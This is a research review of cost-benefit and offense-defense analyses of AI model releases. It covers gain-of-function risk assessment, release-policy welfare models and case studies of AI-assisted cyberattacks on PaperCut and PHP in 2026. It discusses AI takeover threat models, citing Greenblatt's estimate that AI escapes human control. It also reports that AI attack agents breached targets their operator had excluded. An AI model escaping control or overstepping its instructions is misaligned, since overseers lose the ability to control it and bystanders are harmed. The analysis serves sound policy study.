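Programmers can change a faulty line of code, test the change in days and copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. The fix also stops every attack that depends on that flaw. Nobody can rewrite the human immune system like this. A vaccine prepares the body for only one pathogen or a group of related ones. People need individual doses, protection can fade, and a virus can change until the vaccine works less well. There is still no HIV vaccine after decades of research.

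Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest that more investment on both sides would not reliably help defenders. Defenders may not be able to fully block attacks at any one point, and vaccine makers cannot cover every pathogen that someone might use. Discovering a new weakness in human immunity also doesn't leave fewer to exploit, because people still have the weakness afterwards.

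Defenses that work against many pathogens, such as clean indoor air, good masks and screening of DNA orders, are more promising. If a country could afford these measures everywhere, biology might come closer to the pattern in which defenders eventually win. Vaccination can also eradicate a disease, as it did smallpox, but that took a worldwide campaign against a well-known virus that infects only humans.

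Some software resembles an unvaccinated population, because old medical devices and factory equipment may never get a fix. The balance also describes only what a capability does for each side, not how many attackers there are. Criminals attack software every day, while very few people try to cause an epidemic. Biology can therefore favor attackers more than software does and still have fewer attacks, although each successful one might be far worse.

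### Models of AI releases and the data

*The Oracle's Gambit*, by Landolt and colleagues, treats an AI release as a game with three players. A laboratory decides when attackers and defenders get its model, and the two sides then race to exploit or fix a set of flaws. Attackers have to find a flaw and build an attack, while defenders have to find the flaw, write and test a fix, ship it and wait for users to install it. In each round, a player attempts one step and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model it has.

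The averages show why equal access may do little for defenders. Suppose each step has a 25% chance of success per round, shipping takes one round and installation takes another ten. Attackers need eight rounds on average, and defenders need 23 before everyone is protected, which leaves a gap of 15. A better model raises the chance to 50%:

| Who has the better model | Attack ready | Everyone protected | Gap |
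|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Round 8 | Round 23 | 15 rounds |
| Attackers only | Round 4 | Round 23 | 19 rounds |
| Both | Round 4 | Round 17 | 13 rounds |
| Defenders only | Round 8 | Round 17 | 9 rounds |

In this simplified version, equal access helps defenders slightly. In the full game, attackers can also build attacks from released fixes, and Landolt and colleagues find that equal access can leave defenders worse off. They call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place.

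Garfinkel and Dafoe are more optimistic about defenders in the long run because defenders in their model can exhaust the supply of flaws, while the game covers a fixed set of flaws during the release of one generation of AI models. Both analyses are compatible with a temporary advantage for attackers.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a condition under which defenders eventually repair every weakness, even if each becomes harder to find. The chances of repair in successive rounds must add up to infinity. Chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, and a weakness then has a 1% chance of surviving 99 rounds. If the chances fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of all weaknesses survive forever. Even when the condition is met, the guarantee is weak because an attacker may find a weakness before defenders repair it.

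None of these models has yet made a prediction about the effect of a release that later data confirmed. Landolt and colleagues set their game's inputs using vulnerability data and estimates from a panel of language models, so its results depend on how accurate those estimates are. Commey takes the balance as an input, defined as the ratio between the harm that a unit of capability lets attackers do and the harm that an equal unit lets defenders prevent. He keeps the real-world evidence he cites separate from the numbers in his model.

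*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review led by researchers at NIST, is the broadest check on such models. It examined more than 300,000 public records of software flaws from the past decade. In 2026 the number of published flaws more than doubled, and reports of severe flaws that had survived in widely used code for ten years or more became several times as common. Those old flaws suggest that defenders had found only some of the existing flaws, the condition under which Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts that better tools help attackers. But the time from report to fix and the time from publication to attack had not noticeably changed.

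In idw's *Running with the Red Queen* (2026), Landolt cites a website that reports a much more dramatic change, with the time from a flaw's publication to attack falling from 2.3 years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Part of that fall may be because the newest flaws are so recent. Flaws published in 2018 have had eight years for late attacks to raise the average, while a flaw published in 2026 can appear in the data only if attackers used it quickly. A fair comparison would count only attacks that came within a fixed number of days after publication, using the same number for every year.

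## Putting benefits and harms into one calculation

Offense-defense models estimate whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, but they leave out its everyday benefits and irreversible losses. Few researchers have tried to combine all of these in one calculation. The most ambitious attempt concerned viruses rather than AI and did not produce a total.

### The gain-of-function assessment

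Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new trait or strengthens one it already has. Most of it is uncontroversial, but in 2012 two groups reported bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters expected such work to improve surveillance and vaccines. Opponents feared that an accident or a malicious act would start a pandemic. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some of these studies. The National Institutes of Health later hired Gryphon Scientific, a policy analysis firm, for $1.1 million to assess the risks and benefits, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon's December 2015 draft was 1,001 pages long.

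For laboratory accidents, Gryphon multiplied together the chance of an infection outside the laboratory, the chance that the outbreak escapes local control, and the harm a worldwide outbreak would do. *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), a set of presentations to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, shows that Gryphon could estimate much less beyond laboratory accidents.

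| Part of the assessment | What Gryphon estimated | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | How much a modified virus changes the risk, compared with a natural one | A reliable yearly probability |
| Deliberate acts at a laboratory | What follows once one or ten people are infected | How likely such an act is |
| Misuse of published results | Whether the information was already public | Any figure for the risk |
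| Benefits | Which studies offer something that other methods cannot | The probability and size of each benefit |

Even the accident figures were mostly relative. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a working-group draft, points out that a tenfold increase in a tiny risk may not matter, while a small increase in a high risk may matter a lot. The results also depended on the baseline. Gryphon compared modified pandemic flu viruses with the strain that caused the 1918 pandemic, which is already so dangerous that hardly any change makes it much worse. The same experiments would have looked riskier compared with a milder strain.

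The working group concluded that "no direct comparison of risk to benefit" was possible for a proposed study, so the risks and benefits were never expressed in the same unit. That unit could have been deaths. If a line of research would eventually prevent 10,000 flu deaths a year, and an accident would kill 80 million people (Gryphon's figure for a strain like that of 1918), the research would save lives on balance only if it added less than a 1-in-8,000 yearly chance of such an accident. But Gryphon had no estimate of how many deaths the research would prevent or how much it would add to the yearly chance of an accident.

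Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, call the result an "apples-to-oranges" analysis and explain why the benefits were harder to estimate. An accident requires a known series of steps, and analysts can roughly estimate the probability of each, but nobody can list in advance what research might find. With AI models the difficulty is partly reversed, since everyday benefits are easier to measure than rare disasters.

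Experts who discussed the assessment before the board disagreed about whether better data would have helped. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the 2012 experiments, called weighing benefits against risks "impossible/subjective". Another panelist thought Gryphon had biased the comparison in favor of the research. It judged risks over five years but benefits without any time limit, and most of the people it interviewed about benefits supported the work or came from institutions that did. It also included useful and fairly safe studies, such as those that help vaccine strains grow, which the panelist thought made the dangerous studies look better than they were.

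Gryphon's assessment left out some harms entirely. According to Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), the board had asked for an assessment of risks to farm animals and the economy. Casagrande, Meyer and Berger told the board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2015) that Gryphon would cover only human health, partly because there was too little information on the other risks.

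### Commey's welfare model

Commey's July 2026 model combines benefits and harms into one total, using assumed rather than measured numbers. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a period of early access for defenders followed by release of safeguarded weights, immediate release of safeguarded weights, and immediate release of weights with minimal restrictions.

The calculation starts with how long defenders and skilled attackers would each wait for a substitute if the developer restricted its model, and it treats these waits as random. If skilled attackers find substitutes at a rate of *s* per year, the chance that they still lack one after *t* years is e^(−st), and their average wait is 1/s years. Defenders have their own rate. In Commey's baseline, the average wait is about 1.05 years for attackers and about 1.43 years for defenders. An open release gives both groups the model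 immediately.

The next step turns access into harm. At each moment, harm depends on the gap between what attackers and defenders can do, and it grows more than proportionally as the gap widens. Misuse by low-skilled attackers comes on top. Commey subtracts this harm from the benefits at that moment and adds up the results over time, giving less weight to later years. Finally, he subtracts a one-time loss for releases that nobody can recall:

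Welfare = ∫ e^(−rt) × (benefit − harm) dt − irreversible loss

The discount rate *r* is 0.35 a year, so the first two years carry half of the total weight. This may suit a field where models quickly become outdated, but it gives little weight to a catastrophe ten years after release. Commey uses the same rate in all his simulations.

A simpler version, in which harm is proportional to capability, has an exact solution. Attackers would have a substitute anyway for a fraction s/(s + r) of the discounted future, so releasing the model adds only the remaining fraction of the harm they can do with it. Suppose that permanent access for skilled attackers would cause $100 billion of harm, and that all the other effects of a release, good and bad, add up to a gain of $40 billion. The release is then worthwhile if

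40 − 100 × r/(s + r) > 0

With *r* = 0.35, this is true when *s* is above 0.525, meaning attackers would wait less than about 1.9 years on average. Below that rate, controlled access is better.

There isn't always a threshold. If the other effects add up to a loss, perhaps because low-skilled attackers do a lot of damage, the release isn't worthwhile, however soon attackers would have found a substitute. If they add up to more than $100 billion, the release is worthwhile even if attackers would never have found one. "They'll get it soon anyway" is therefore a good argument for release only when the other effects add up to a gain.

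### Whether a head start is long enough

A defender-first window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate *m* and the window lasts *T* years, Commey shows that the probability of this is

P = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)T))

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat the attackers if the window never closes. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

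In Commey's pessimistic example, m = 0.5 and s = 4, so defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year window has about a 0.11 probability of success, and an unlimited window would raise that only to 1/9 (about 0.111).

The result is more hopeful with measured figures. AISI's range for how far open models lag has a midpoint of 5.5 months, so s = 12/5.5 = 2.18 per year. In 2025, the median time for organizations to fully patch a flaw was 43 days. The median of exponentially distributed times is 0.693/m, so m = 5.88 per year. For a window of half a year, P is about 0.72.

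| Defenders' deployment | Attackers' substitute | Window | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years on average | 3 months on average | 1 year | 0.11 |
| 43 days (median) | 5.5 months on average | 6 months | 0.72 |
| 43 days (median) | After exactly 5.5 months | 6 months | 0.93 |
| 226 days on average | 5.5 months on average | 6 months | 0.36 |

The third row uses the same averages as the second, but with a fixed date for when attackers get a substitute. Under Commey's formula, a substitute is equally likely to turn up in any month, which implies a 17% chance that attackers have one within the first month. The published lags cluster between four and seven months, so a fairly predictable date may be more realistic, at least for attackers who rely on open models. Attackers who can steal a model might get one much sooner.

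The last row is for a defender who waits five months for access and then needs 76 days to write, test and install a fix. If every such defender took exactly that long, they would all finish after the window closed, and the probability would be zero instead of 0.36. The 43-day median is also optimistic because it leaves out organizations that never finished patching.

If the success probability is 0.72 and the selected defenders look after a fifth of the exposed systems, the window will on average protect about 14% of exposed systems in time, not 72% of the public.

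### Which policy wins in the simulation

Commey then ran the full model at 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly over ranges that he chose.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

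Welfare is in arbitrary units, and only the differences between policies matter. At the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years has the highest welfare by a narrow margin. Commey warns against reading this result as a recommendation, because the model capped the window at two years and the best length was close to that cap.

The shares count combinations of assumptions and are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. They also depend on the ranges Commey chooses for those assumptions. Controlled access comes out best in 7.7% of combinations with his narrower ranges and 32.3% with his widest, where it almost ties with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

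In this model, which option comes out best depends more on misuse by low-skilled attackers and the extra benefits of wider access than on how fast skilled attackers substitute. As low-skilled misuse goes from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, the share of cases in which controlled access comes out best rises from 2.5% to 38.2%. That share falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the extra benefits of wider access increase, and from 25.3% to 12.9% as skilled attackers substitute faster. Researchers have put a great deal of work into measuring how far open models lag behind, but there are hardly any measurements of the two inputs that matter more.

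### A release game with inputs from a language model

*The Oracle's Gambit*, also from July 2026, covers less of the benefit-harm calculation but recommends a specific head start for defenders. In its game-theoretic model, a laboratory chooses how long that head start lasts. The laboratory's payoff is the damage defenders avoid minus a penalty for each week of delay, so that penalty has to account for all the ordinary benefits of a wider release.

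Nobody has measured how likely attackers or defenders are to complete a step, such as testing a fix, in a given week. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.1 estimate these chances from benchmark results while playing five kinds of security specialist. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the average estimated chance of building an attack in a given week rose from 14% to 26%, while the chance of testing a fix rose only from 29% to 37%.

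With those inputs and two flaws in the game, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than a simultaneous release would. To test the robustness of this result, the researchers repeatedly solved a one-flaw version of the game, drawing the weekly chances at random from the spread of the panel's answers. Giving defenders the model first was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on which pair of successive models they compared.

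That range reflects only the disagreement among five roles assigned to one language model, GPT-5.1. If the model's assumptions about how benchmark scores translate into real work are wrong, all five estimates will probably be wrong in the same direction. The length of the window also depends heavily on the number of flaws. It was 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two, and real software has thousands.

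The delay cost is also an assumption. The researchers set it at 0.05, where 1 is the damage from one week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. If a withheld model would be worth $100 million a week to everyone else, that figure fits only if such attacks cost $2 billion a week. The researchers found that some window remained best across the range of delay costs they tried for this model.

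In the game, attackers also cannot get a substitute elsewhere, so they stay a full generation behind until the window closes. If the average wait for a substitute is 5.5 months, Commey's formula gives only a 37% chance that attackers would still lack one after 24 weeks. The case for some head start looks fairly solid because defenders have more steps to complete, but the case for 24 weeks in particular is weak.

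### An estimate that puts deaths on both sides

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly weighs the benefits and harms of releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, but he thinks the benefits are probably larger.

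Greenblatt's estimate of deaths starts from COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. He thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like that by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the rest of his estimate has to come from a higher probability or from worse events, such as one attack inspiring others. By comparison, Righetti's model implies about 12,000 extra deaths a year from AI help. Greenblatt calls his figure quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many competent would-be attackers there are.

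If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model only as a service. Greenblatt doubts that it would, so he considers such a release harmful when only ordinary benefits are counted.

Greenblatt's conclusion changes because of a much larger risk, that AI systems will eventually escape human control and take power. He puts the chance of this at about 30%, and he expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion expected deaths. Open weights let researchers outside AI companies study and modify capable models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks both effects reduce the chance of a takeover.

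One year's 100,000 pandemic deaths are about one part in 16,000 of those 1.6 billion takeover deaths. If a year of open access lowers takeover deaths by more than that, it saves lives overall. Because this threshold is so low, the result depends far more on whether open access raises or lowers takeover deaths than on the size of the change. Greenblatt notes that open weights could also speed up AI progress in general, which he thinks is probably bad. If the net effect raised takeover deaths by one part in 16,000, the release would cause twice as many deaths as the pandemics alone. No study comes close to being able to detect effects this small in either direction.

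The conclusion doesn't hold for people who think a takeover is very unlikely, who trust governments and companies to handle it, or who think safety researchers could get what they need through special access to closed models. Greenblatt says such access would make the benefits of open weights much smaller. He doesn't campaign for open-weight releases, because the deaths would be a serious harm and the gain is uncertain. He expects open weights to become harmful once models can greatly accelerate AI research or spread and maintain themselves without human help.

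His baseline is a world in which nobody publishes a model of this kind and closed models have strong safeguards. Once one such open model exists, the next release causes fewer additional deaths, but it also helps safety research less, because outside researchers already have a capable model to study.

### Working backward from the decision

In break-even analysis, analysts calculate what value an unknown input would need to have for the decision to change, then judge whether that value is plausible. Greenblatt's figure of 0.1% to 1% of economic output is one example. Gryphon used this method for deliberate acts, whose probability it could not estimate. It calculated that the risk from these acts would match that of laboratory accidents if someone secretly infected a member of the public only once every 50 to 200 years. Gryphon judged that such thefts and sabotage had happened often enough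 for security to deserve as much attention as safety.

The method is most useful when it shows that a disagreement doesn't change the decision. In Righetti's scenario, AI help raises the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic by 0.85 percentage points, while his reviewers' median answers imply a rise of 0.5 points. An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people costs $12.5 trillion at $5 million per life. If one release caused the whole increase, its benefits would have to reach about $106 billion a year to break even on Righetti's figures, and about $62 billion on his reviewers'. A release worth $20 billion a year falls short on both estimates. The choice of estimate changes the decision only for releases worth between $62 billion and $106 billion a year.

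Farquhar and colleagues propose a procedure for including expected harm in research funding decisions. Risk experts estimate a project's expected harm in money, and the funder adds it to the project's cost. If a $1 million study carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million people, the expected loss is ten lives, or $50 million at $5 million per life. Reviewers then decide whether the study is worth $51 million, which they can do without putting a figure on its benefits.

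Either a government body or insurers selling compulsory liability cover could set the price. Insurers would have a reason to be careful, because they would lose money if they got it wrong. But a pandemic could bankrupt even the largest insurer, so the law would have to cap their liability, and premiums would then leave out the worst outcomes. Insurance also works badly for misuse, because it is hard to prove in court that an attacker relied on a particular publication. It would also be hard to prove that an attacker relied on a particular open-weight model, so for those models it is probably more practical for a government body to set the price.

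### The value of finding out first

If the break-even point lies within the plausible range, it may be worth delaying the decision and collecting evidence first. The value of information is how much the expected result improves when the decision can change in response to the evidence.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that misuse will be low and a 30% chance that it will be high. Over five years, releasing the model would gain $200 million if misuse is low and lose $400 million if it is high. The expected value of release is $20 million, so the developer should release the model. If the developer could first learn which case was true, it would release only if misuse would be low, for an expected value of $140 million. Perfect information is therefore worth $120 million. A test that gives the right answer 80% of the time is worth $68 million, minus the cost of the test and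 of the delay. For comparison, the Boston laboratory trial cost $1.9 million.

Evidence that could not change the decision has no value in this sense. Commey lists six quantities that his model needs and nobody has measured, including the extra defensive work that broad access produces and the harm from attackers who act only because a release is public. His simulation suggests measuring that harm first. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the results depend most on how quickly defenders can write and test fixes. In biology, basic facts about accidents are missing. The NSABB working group recommended that the government consider collecting data on them. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, two members of the firm that did the assessment, called for more research on laboratory safety.

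Analysts can use the same reasoning to estimate part of the irreversible loss, which the welfare models assume. If the developer in the example can withdraw its model after one year of high misuse, it loses $80 million in the bad case instead of $400 million, and the expected value rises from $20 million to $116 million. The ability to withdraw the model is therefore worth $96 million, and the developer gives it up by publishing the weights. If an analyst has already counted five years of misuse for the open release, subtracting the $96 million as well would count the same loss twice.

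### How much weight a catastrophe deserves

All these calculations use averages, and for rare disasters an average can depend almost entirely on the worst outcome the analyst considers possible. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 10,000 people is one in 1,000, and attacks at least 100 times as deadly are ten times less likely, with the same pattern continuing at larger scales. If no attack could kill more than a million people, the expected toll is about 190 deaths a year. If an attack could kill everyone, it is about 17,900, and the difference comes entirely from attacks that kill more than a million people, on which nobody has data.

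A panelist at the gain-of-function meeting warned that multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer. If an attack is equally likely to have a 0.1% chance of killing 1 million people or a 0.5% chance of killing 9 million, multiplying the average chance (0.3%) by the average toll (5 million) gives 15,000 expected deaths. The correct figure is 23,000, because the higher chance goes with the higher toll.

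Some people conclude that a decision rule should give catastrophes extra weight. In this invented example, the choice of rule decides the outcome even though everyone agrees on the inputs:

| Option | Yearly benefit | Added yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe | Expected net benefit | With the catastrophe counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | $10bn | 0 | +$10bn | +$10bn |
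| General access with safeguards | $40bn | 0.1% | +$30bn | +$20bn |
| Open weights | $100bn | 0.6% | +$40bn | −$20bn |

A developer that maximizes expected net benefit publishes the model's weights. One that counts the harm from the catastrophe double chooses general access, as does one that rejects any option with an added risk above 0.2% a year. A developer that considers only the worst possible outcome gives access only to vetted users.

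People who favor giving extra weight to catastrophic losses argue that averages are a good guide when losses and gains even out over many decisions, which can't happen if one loss is too large to recover from. They also argue that estimates are least reliable for extreme events. For reasons of fairness, the NSABB working group wanted funders to consider how research distributes risks and benefits across the world, since a pandemic would kill people who never agreed to the research. One panelist wanted to bar any experiment that could start a pandemic unless it offered an extraordinary benefit that nothing else could provide.

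The main objection to giving harms extra weight is that a death in a pandemic is no worse than a death from a disease that research could have prevented. A rule that counts the pandemic death double will sometimes let more people die. Daniel Jernigan of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention complained in 2016 that theoretical accidents seemed to carry more weight than the flu that was already killing people. A strict worst-case rule has the further problem that withholding a model or banning research can also end in catastrophe, for instance if a natural pandemic arrives before the vaccine that the research would have produced.

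Giving extra weight to catastrophes can count in favor of the releases Greenblatt describes, even though they could lead to catastrophic misuse. He argues that open weights make an AI takeover less likely. If he is right, release reduces the risk of the larger catastrophe.

It helps to separate the factual part of the disagreement from the part about values. Analysts who believe their models miss the worst outcomes should raise the estimated probability or size of those outcomes and explain why, so that others can check the correction. Giving those outcomes any further weight is a judgment about how much risk people should have to accept. Farquhar and colleagues would leave that judgment to publicly accountable bodies and have risk experts estimate only the probabilities.

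## Checking the estimates against events after release

Developers and governments have to estimate net benefit before a release, but researchers can later check those estimates against what attackers did. The best test so far is Z.ai's publication of GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026, because the model came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks and anyone could download it.

### A release as a natural experiment

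In a natural experiment, researchers study an event they did not arrange, such as a new law, by comparing people or places it affected with others it did not. To study a model release this way, they would first write down a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, with a measure, a date and a size. They might predict that attackers will exploit at least 25 new flaws a month by December, since a vaguer prediction such as "attacks will get worse" fits almost any outcome.

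The next step is to compare attack rates before and after the release. Attacks also rise and fall for other reasons, so the researchers need a control group of targets that the model does not help anyone attack. With invented figures:

| Attacks per month | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the model can attack | 40 | 70 |
| Targets it cannot attack | 20 | 25 |

Attacks on the control group rose by 25%. If attacks on the other targets would have risen by the same proportion without the release, there would have been 50 a month, so the release accounts for 20 extra attacks a month rather than 30. This estimate is too high if some attackers moved from the control group to the easier targets.

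Real control groups are hard to find. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox but failed against Chrome, so researchers could compare attacks on the two browsers before and after August, using Chrome as the control. The comparison would be imperfect, since a more skilled user might get further against Chrome with the model.

Finally, the researchers would look for direct evidence that attackers used the released model, for instance in tools left on a victim's machine. Without such evidence, a rise in attacks after the release could be a coincidence.

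Several things can defeat this method:

- **Slow detection.** The most recent months always look safer than they were, because victims have not yet discovered every attack. GreyNoise, a company that watches for attacks with a worldwide network of sensors, reported in *An Active Intrusion Campaign Against Check Point Security Management Servers* that intruders had attacked at least 22 organizations between October 17 and November 2. It published this only after the attacks it had confirmed were over.
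- **Secret attacks.** If a model mostly helps spies, the public record may show no effect at all.
- **Simultaneous releases.** Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and closed models improved over the same months. A before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from those of GLM-5.3.
- **More reporting.** Suppose there are 100 attacks every month, and investigators find 20% of them before a release and 40% after it because they are looking harder. Recorded attacks double although nothing has changed. A control group corrects for this only if investigators also look harder at the control targets.

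### What people predicted in April

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, several people said what they expected to happen if such a model spread, and Lambert later collected some of their statements. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Anthropic wrote that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote, "It would be chaos," and expected attackers to get zero-days for essentially all software.

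None of these statements included a date or a measure. Wiblin's is the easiest to refute because a disaster should be visible, while Anthropic's is the hardest because something that "could be" may never happen.

Lambert based his argument about an April release on how little seemed to have changed in the first month or so after GLM-5.3's weights came out. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked, and that there would have been more security incidents but no disaster. He wrote this a few weeks before the October wave of flaws.

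This argument has two weaknesses. A month is a short time for attackers to adopt a new tool and for victims to notice attacks. GLM-5.3 also came out about four months after selected defenders had begun using Mythos Preview to repair software. A leak in April would have given attackers the capability before most of those repairs, so little visible harm in September is weaker evidence about the effects of an April leak than Lambert assumed.

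### The attack on print servers

On August 31, an attacker who probably speaks Russian used AI to build attacks on PaperCut, a print management program. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes how the attacker practiced on a private copy of the software and then sent hundreds of AI agents against real servers. The agents broke into at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Schools and other educational organizations made up 204 of the victims, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base.

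*AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an attacker using AI agents went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in less than four hours. The agents later broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. They also broke into organizations in Russia, China and other countries that the attacker had told them to avoid, so the harm from such a campaign can exceed what the attacker intends.

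The number of victims overstates how far the agents got. They collected login details from 280 victims but gained full control of the network at only 12, or 3% of the identified organizations. The security company Blackpoint told The Hacker News that it could not confirm the attacker's goal (*PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances*, 2026). The attacker may have planned to sell the access to other criminals, in which case much of the damage would come later and might never appear in records of this campaign.

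The campaign is good evidence that AI agents can attack hundreds of organizations at once, but not that the release of GLM-5.3 made this possible. The attack came about two weeks after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which seems to fit the April predictions, but the agents used a DeepSeek model, run through OpenAI's Codex software. GreyNoise had also been tracking attacks from the same internet address since early July, before GLM-5.3 was public. The attacker was therefore already active and had another model to use.

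It also confirms the concern about patch gaps, because the agents succeeded against organizations that had not installed the emergency fixes PaperCut had released in late August.

### The PHP flaws of October

The programming language PHP runs a large share of the world's websites. In August, an audit paid for by OpenAI found that attackers could use two old flaws in PHP to take over a web server. According to OpenAI, the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, to find a critical flaw, and another company, Wiz, independently found both flaws. Over the next two months, OpenAI, PHP's maintainers and several companies secretly prepared fixes and other protections.

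Everything was due to be published on October 21, but the secret got out some hours early. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, whose company shipped repaired versions before the agreed time. His team had heard the previous Friday that something was coming in PHP, and found the flaw that night using a leading AI model and little more than an instruction to look for bad vulnerabilities.

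Attackers had started even earlier. Amazon's decoy servers, which record attacks, logged the first attempt on October 17, four days before the fix. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Someone may have leaked them, or the attacker may have found them with an AI model, as Lorenc's team did. Only the second explanation would be evidence about the spread of AI capability, and it would be evidence about GLM-5.3 only if the attacker had used that model.

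The recorded start date also depends on who was watching. The earliest attempt recorded in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), which uses a much smaller set of decoys, came only about 16 hours before the fix. If Amazon had not been looking, the attack would appear to have begun days later than it did.

After the announcement, attempts rose from thousands in ten hours to millions by the end of the day. Successful attacks were far rarer:

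| Who counted | Period | Attempts | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, a web security company | To late October 21 | Millions | None reported |
| Defiant, which protects over 5 million websites | To October 22 | More than 74,000 | 0 |
| GreyNoise | October 21–28 | 209,276 | 2, both on its own sensors |

A count of attempts is a poor measure of harm because one person can send thousands automatically, and researchers send some too. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports 209,276 attempts from only 414 addresses.

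Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that hackers linked to China used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network linked to the US government. Twenty-four firewalls is a small number for flaws in such common software, but a breach of one government network could matter more than breaches of thousands of blogs. SC Media UK's headline described the same situation: *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

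Mowshowitz compares the episode to the year-2000 computer bug, which did little damage because people had worked hard to fix it. Some sites went offline or stopped accepting posts while they waited for the fix. The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, used Claude to repair its older versions of PHP and tested the repairs with models running on its own machines. The outages and repair work were burdens as well as signs of successful defense, and nobody has added them up.

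It is hard to say whether AI did more good or harm here. The flaws had been in PHP for about 14 years, and someone had noticed them in 2024 without recognizing how serious they were. If attackers would soon have found the flaws themselves, the audit may have prevented a much worse outcome. If attackers would have taken years to find them, the audit brought forward both the repair and a wave of attacks on everyone who was slow to install it. Many servers still run outdated versions, as Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, so those attacks could continue for a long time.

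### Flaws found, flaws exploited and damage done

The two cases show what can happen but not how often. For that, the most useful data come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives the main figures. The number of newly published flaws more than doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The figures for exploited flaws cover periods of different lengths, so monthly rates are easier to compare:

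| | 2025 | January–August 2026 | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited | 127 (10.6 a month) | 141 (17.6 a month) | +67% |
| High-risk flaws exploited | 28 (2.3 a month) | 75 (9.4 a month) | 4 times |
| Zero-days exploited | 8 a month | 11 a month | +38% |

Zero-days account for three of the seven additional exploited flaws per month. Attackers exploited the other four after a fix or announcement. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to turn published fixes into attacks, which would agree with the laboratory tests on Firefox and Windows. But there is a simpler explanation for part of the rise. If attackers always exploit the same share of published flaws, publishing twice as many will double the number they exploit, even if their tools stay the same.

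That explanation works less well for the most dangerous flaws. Google rated 97% of the flaws that AI had probably discovered as low or medium risk, the same share as for the others. AI discovery has therefore not made high-risk flaws a larger share of the total, yet attackers exploited four times as many high-risk flaws per month. Either attackers have become better at choosing and using these flaws, or investigators have become better at noticing their use.

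Attackers can also exploit flaws that defenders find with AI. Hacktron, an AI research agent, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that became public in February. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days, and five more within a week, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The attackers stole data and installed cryptocurrency-mining programs on victims' machines.

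Only 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026 had been exploited by the end of August, but the number of exploited flaws is a better guide to the danger than this percentage. The percentage falls whenever defenders publish more flaws that nobody would have attacked, and it includes flaws published in August, which attackers had had only days to use.

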